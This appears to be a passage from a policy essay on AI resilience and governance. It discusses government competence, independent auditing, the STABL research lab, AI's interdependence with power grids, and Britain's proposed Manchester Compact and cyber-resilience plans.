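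The other difficulty is that resilience needs competent government, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede. They say the US federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Restriction looks attractive because a president can impose it on AI companies with a single order.

Restriction also needs a competent government, which has to inspect data centers, judge models and resist pressure from companies that want favorable licenses. Little may be lost if an incompetent agency without auditors has no power over AI, but such an agency can do a great deal of damage if it licenses every model.

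A weak government can begin with protections that need little administration. Courts can refuse to enforce agreements that silence employees, and employees can sue on their own behalf. A law can require companies to publish test results without an official having to request them. States, cities and foreign regulators can act when the national government does not. These measures don't replace well-funded investigators, and a government may need to build up its investigative staff while it still has enough experienced people to train new ones.

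Private money can help, but it may compromise independence. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. That is enough to pay for many researchers and auditors, but any who examine OpenAI will be examining a company that their funder oversees. The foundation could reduce this problem by giving an independent trust many years of funding at once, so that the foundation could not cut off critics.

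### What current plans protect

In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a nonprofit research organization. They want resilience to become central to managing AI risk and consider it the most neglected defense at present. They also think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. STABL plans to test how well AI can do open-ended work, measure its benefits and harms, and propose ways to strengthen institutions. This would mainly help people notice problems and find their causes. STABL cannot make anyone act on its findings, but it can give critics evidence that does not come from an AI company.

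In the Carnegie Endowment's December 2026 agenda on the systems that daily life depends on, Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and exposed themselves to attacks they still struggle to stop. They point out that AI depends on electricity and communications, while power and communications companies increasingly depend on AI. A blackout could therefore disable the software that engineers need to end it.

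Under the two-part rule, a power company should keep enough people who can run the network without AI. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by going to substations and working the switches by hand. Keeping such engineers costs money every year, even if no attack comes, but a blackout stays recoverable only if someone knows how to restore power. Their skills protect the electricity supply, which newspapers, courts and government offices need to keep working.

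Britain has the most political plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and they report incidents quickly.
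- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three would strengthen correction if governments enforced them. The ability to step in matters a great deal because knowing about a failure is of little use if nobody can stop it. But that guardrail is not yet fully in place. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, according to the AI Security Institute, current safety methods have "significant limitations" and there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

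The compact also depends on other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of Parliament want stronger oversight at home. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. If either refuses, Britain may have used up a year of its adaptation buffer without getting the agreement or the law.

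Britain is preparing for ordinary cyberattacks. The government's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The latest budget adds £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defenses that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money would mostly reduce recoverable harms. The reports would also help investigators spot patterns that no single hospital could see.

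The British plans are weaker on checking the government itself. Burnham announced them days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Yet the government has promised only to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. The compact's independent experts would check AI developers, but none of the four guardrails provides for independent checks on how governments use AI. The AI Security Institute is itself part of a government department. G20 governments could fill this gap by agreeing to report their own AI failures, including those of police and benefit offices, to auditors whom ministers cannot dismiss.
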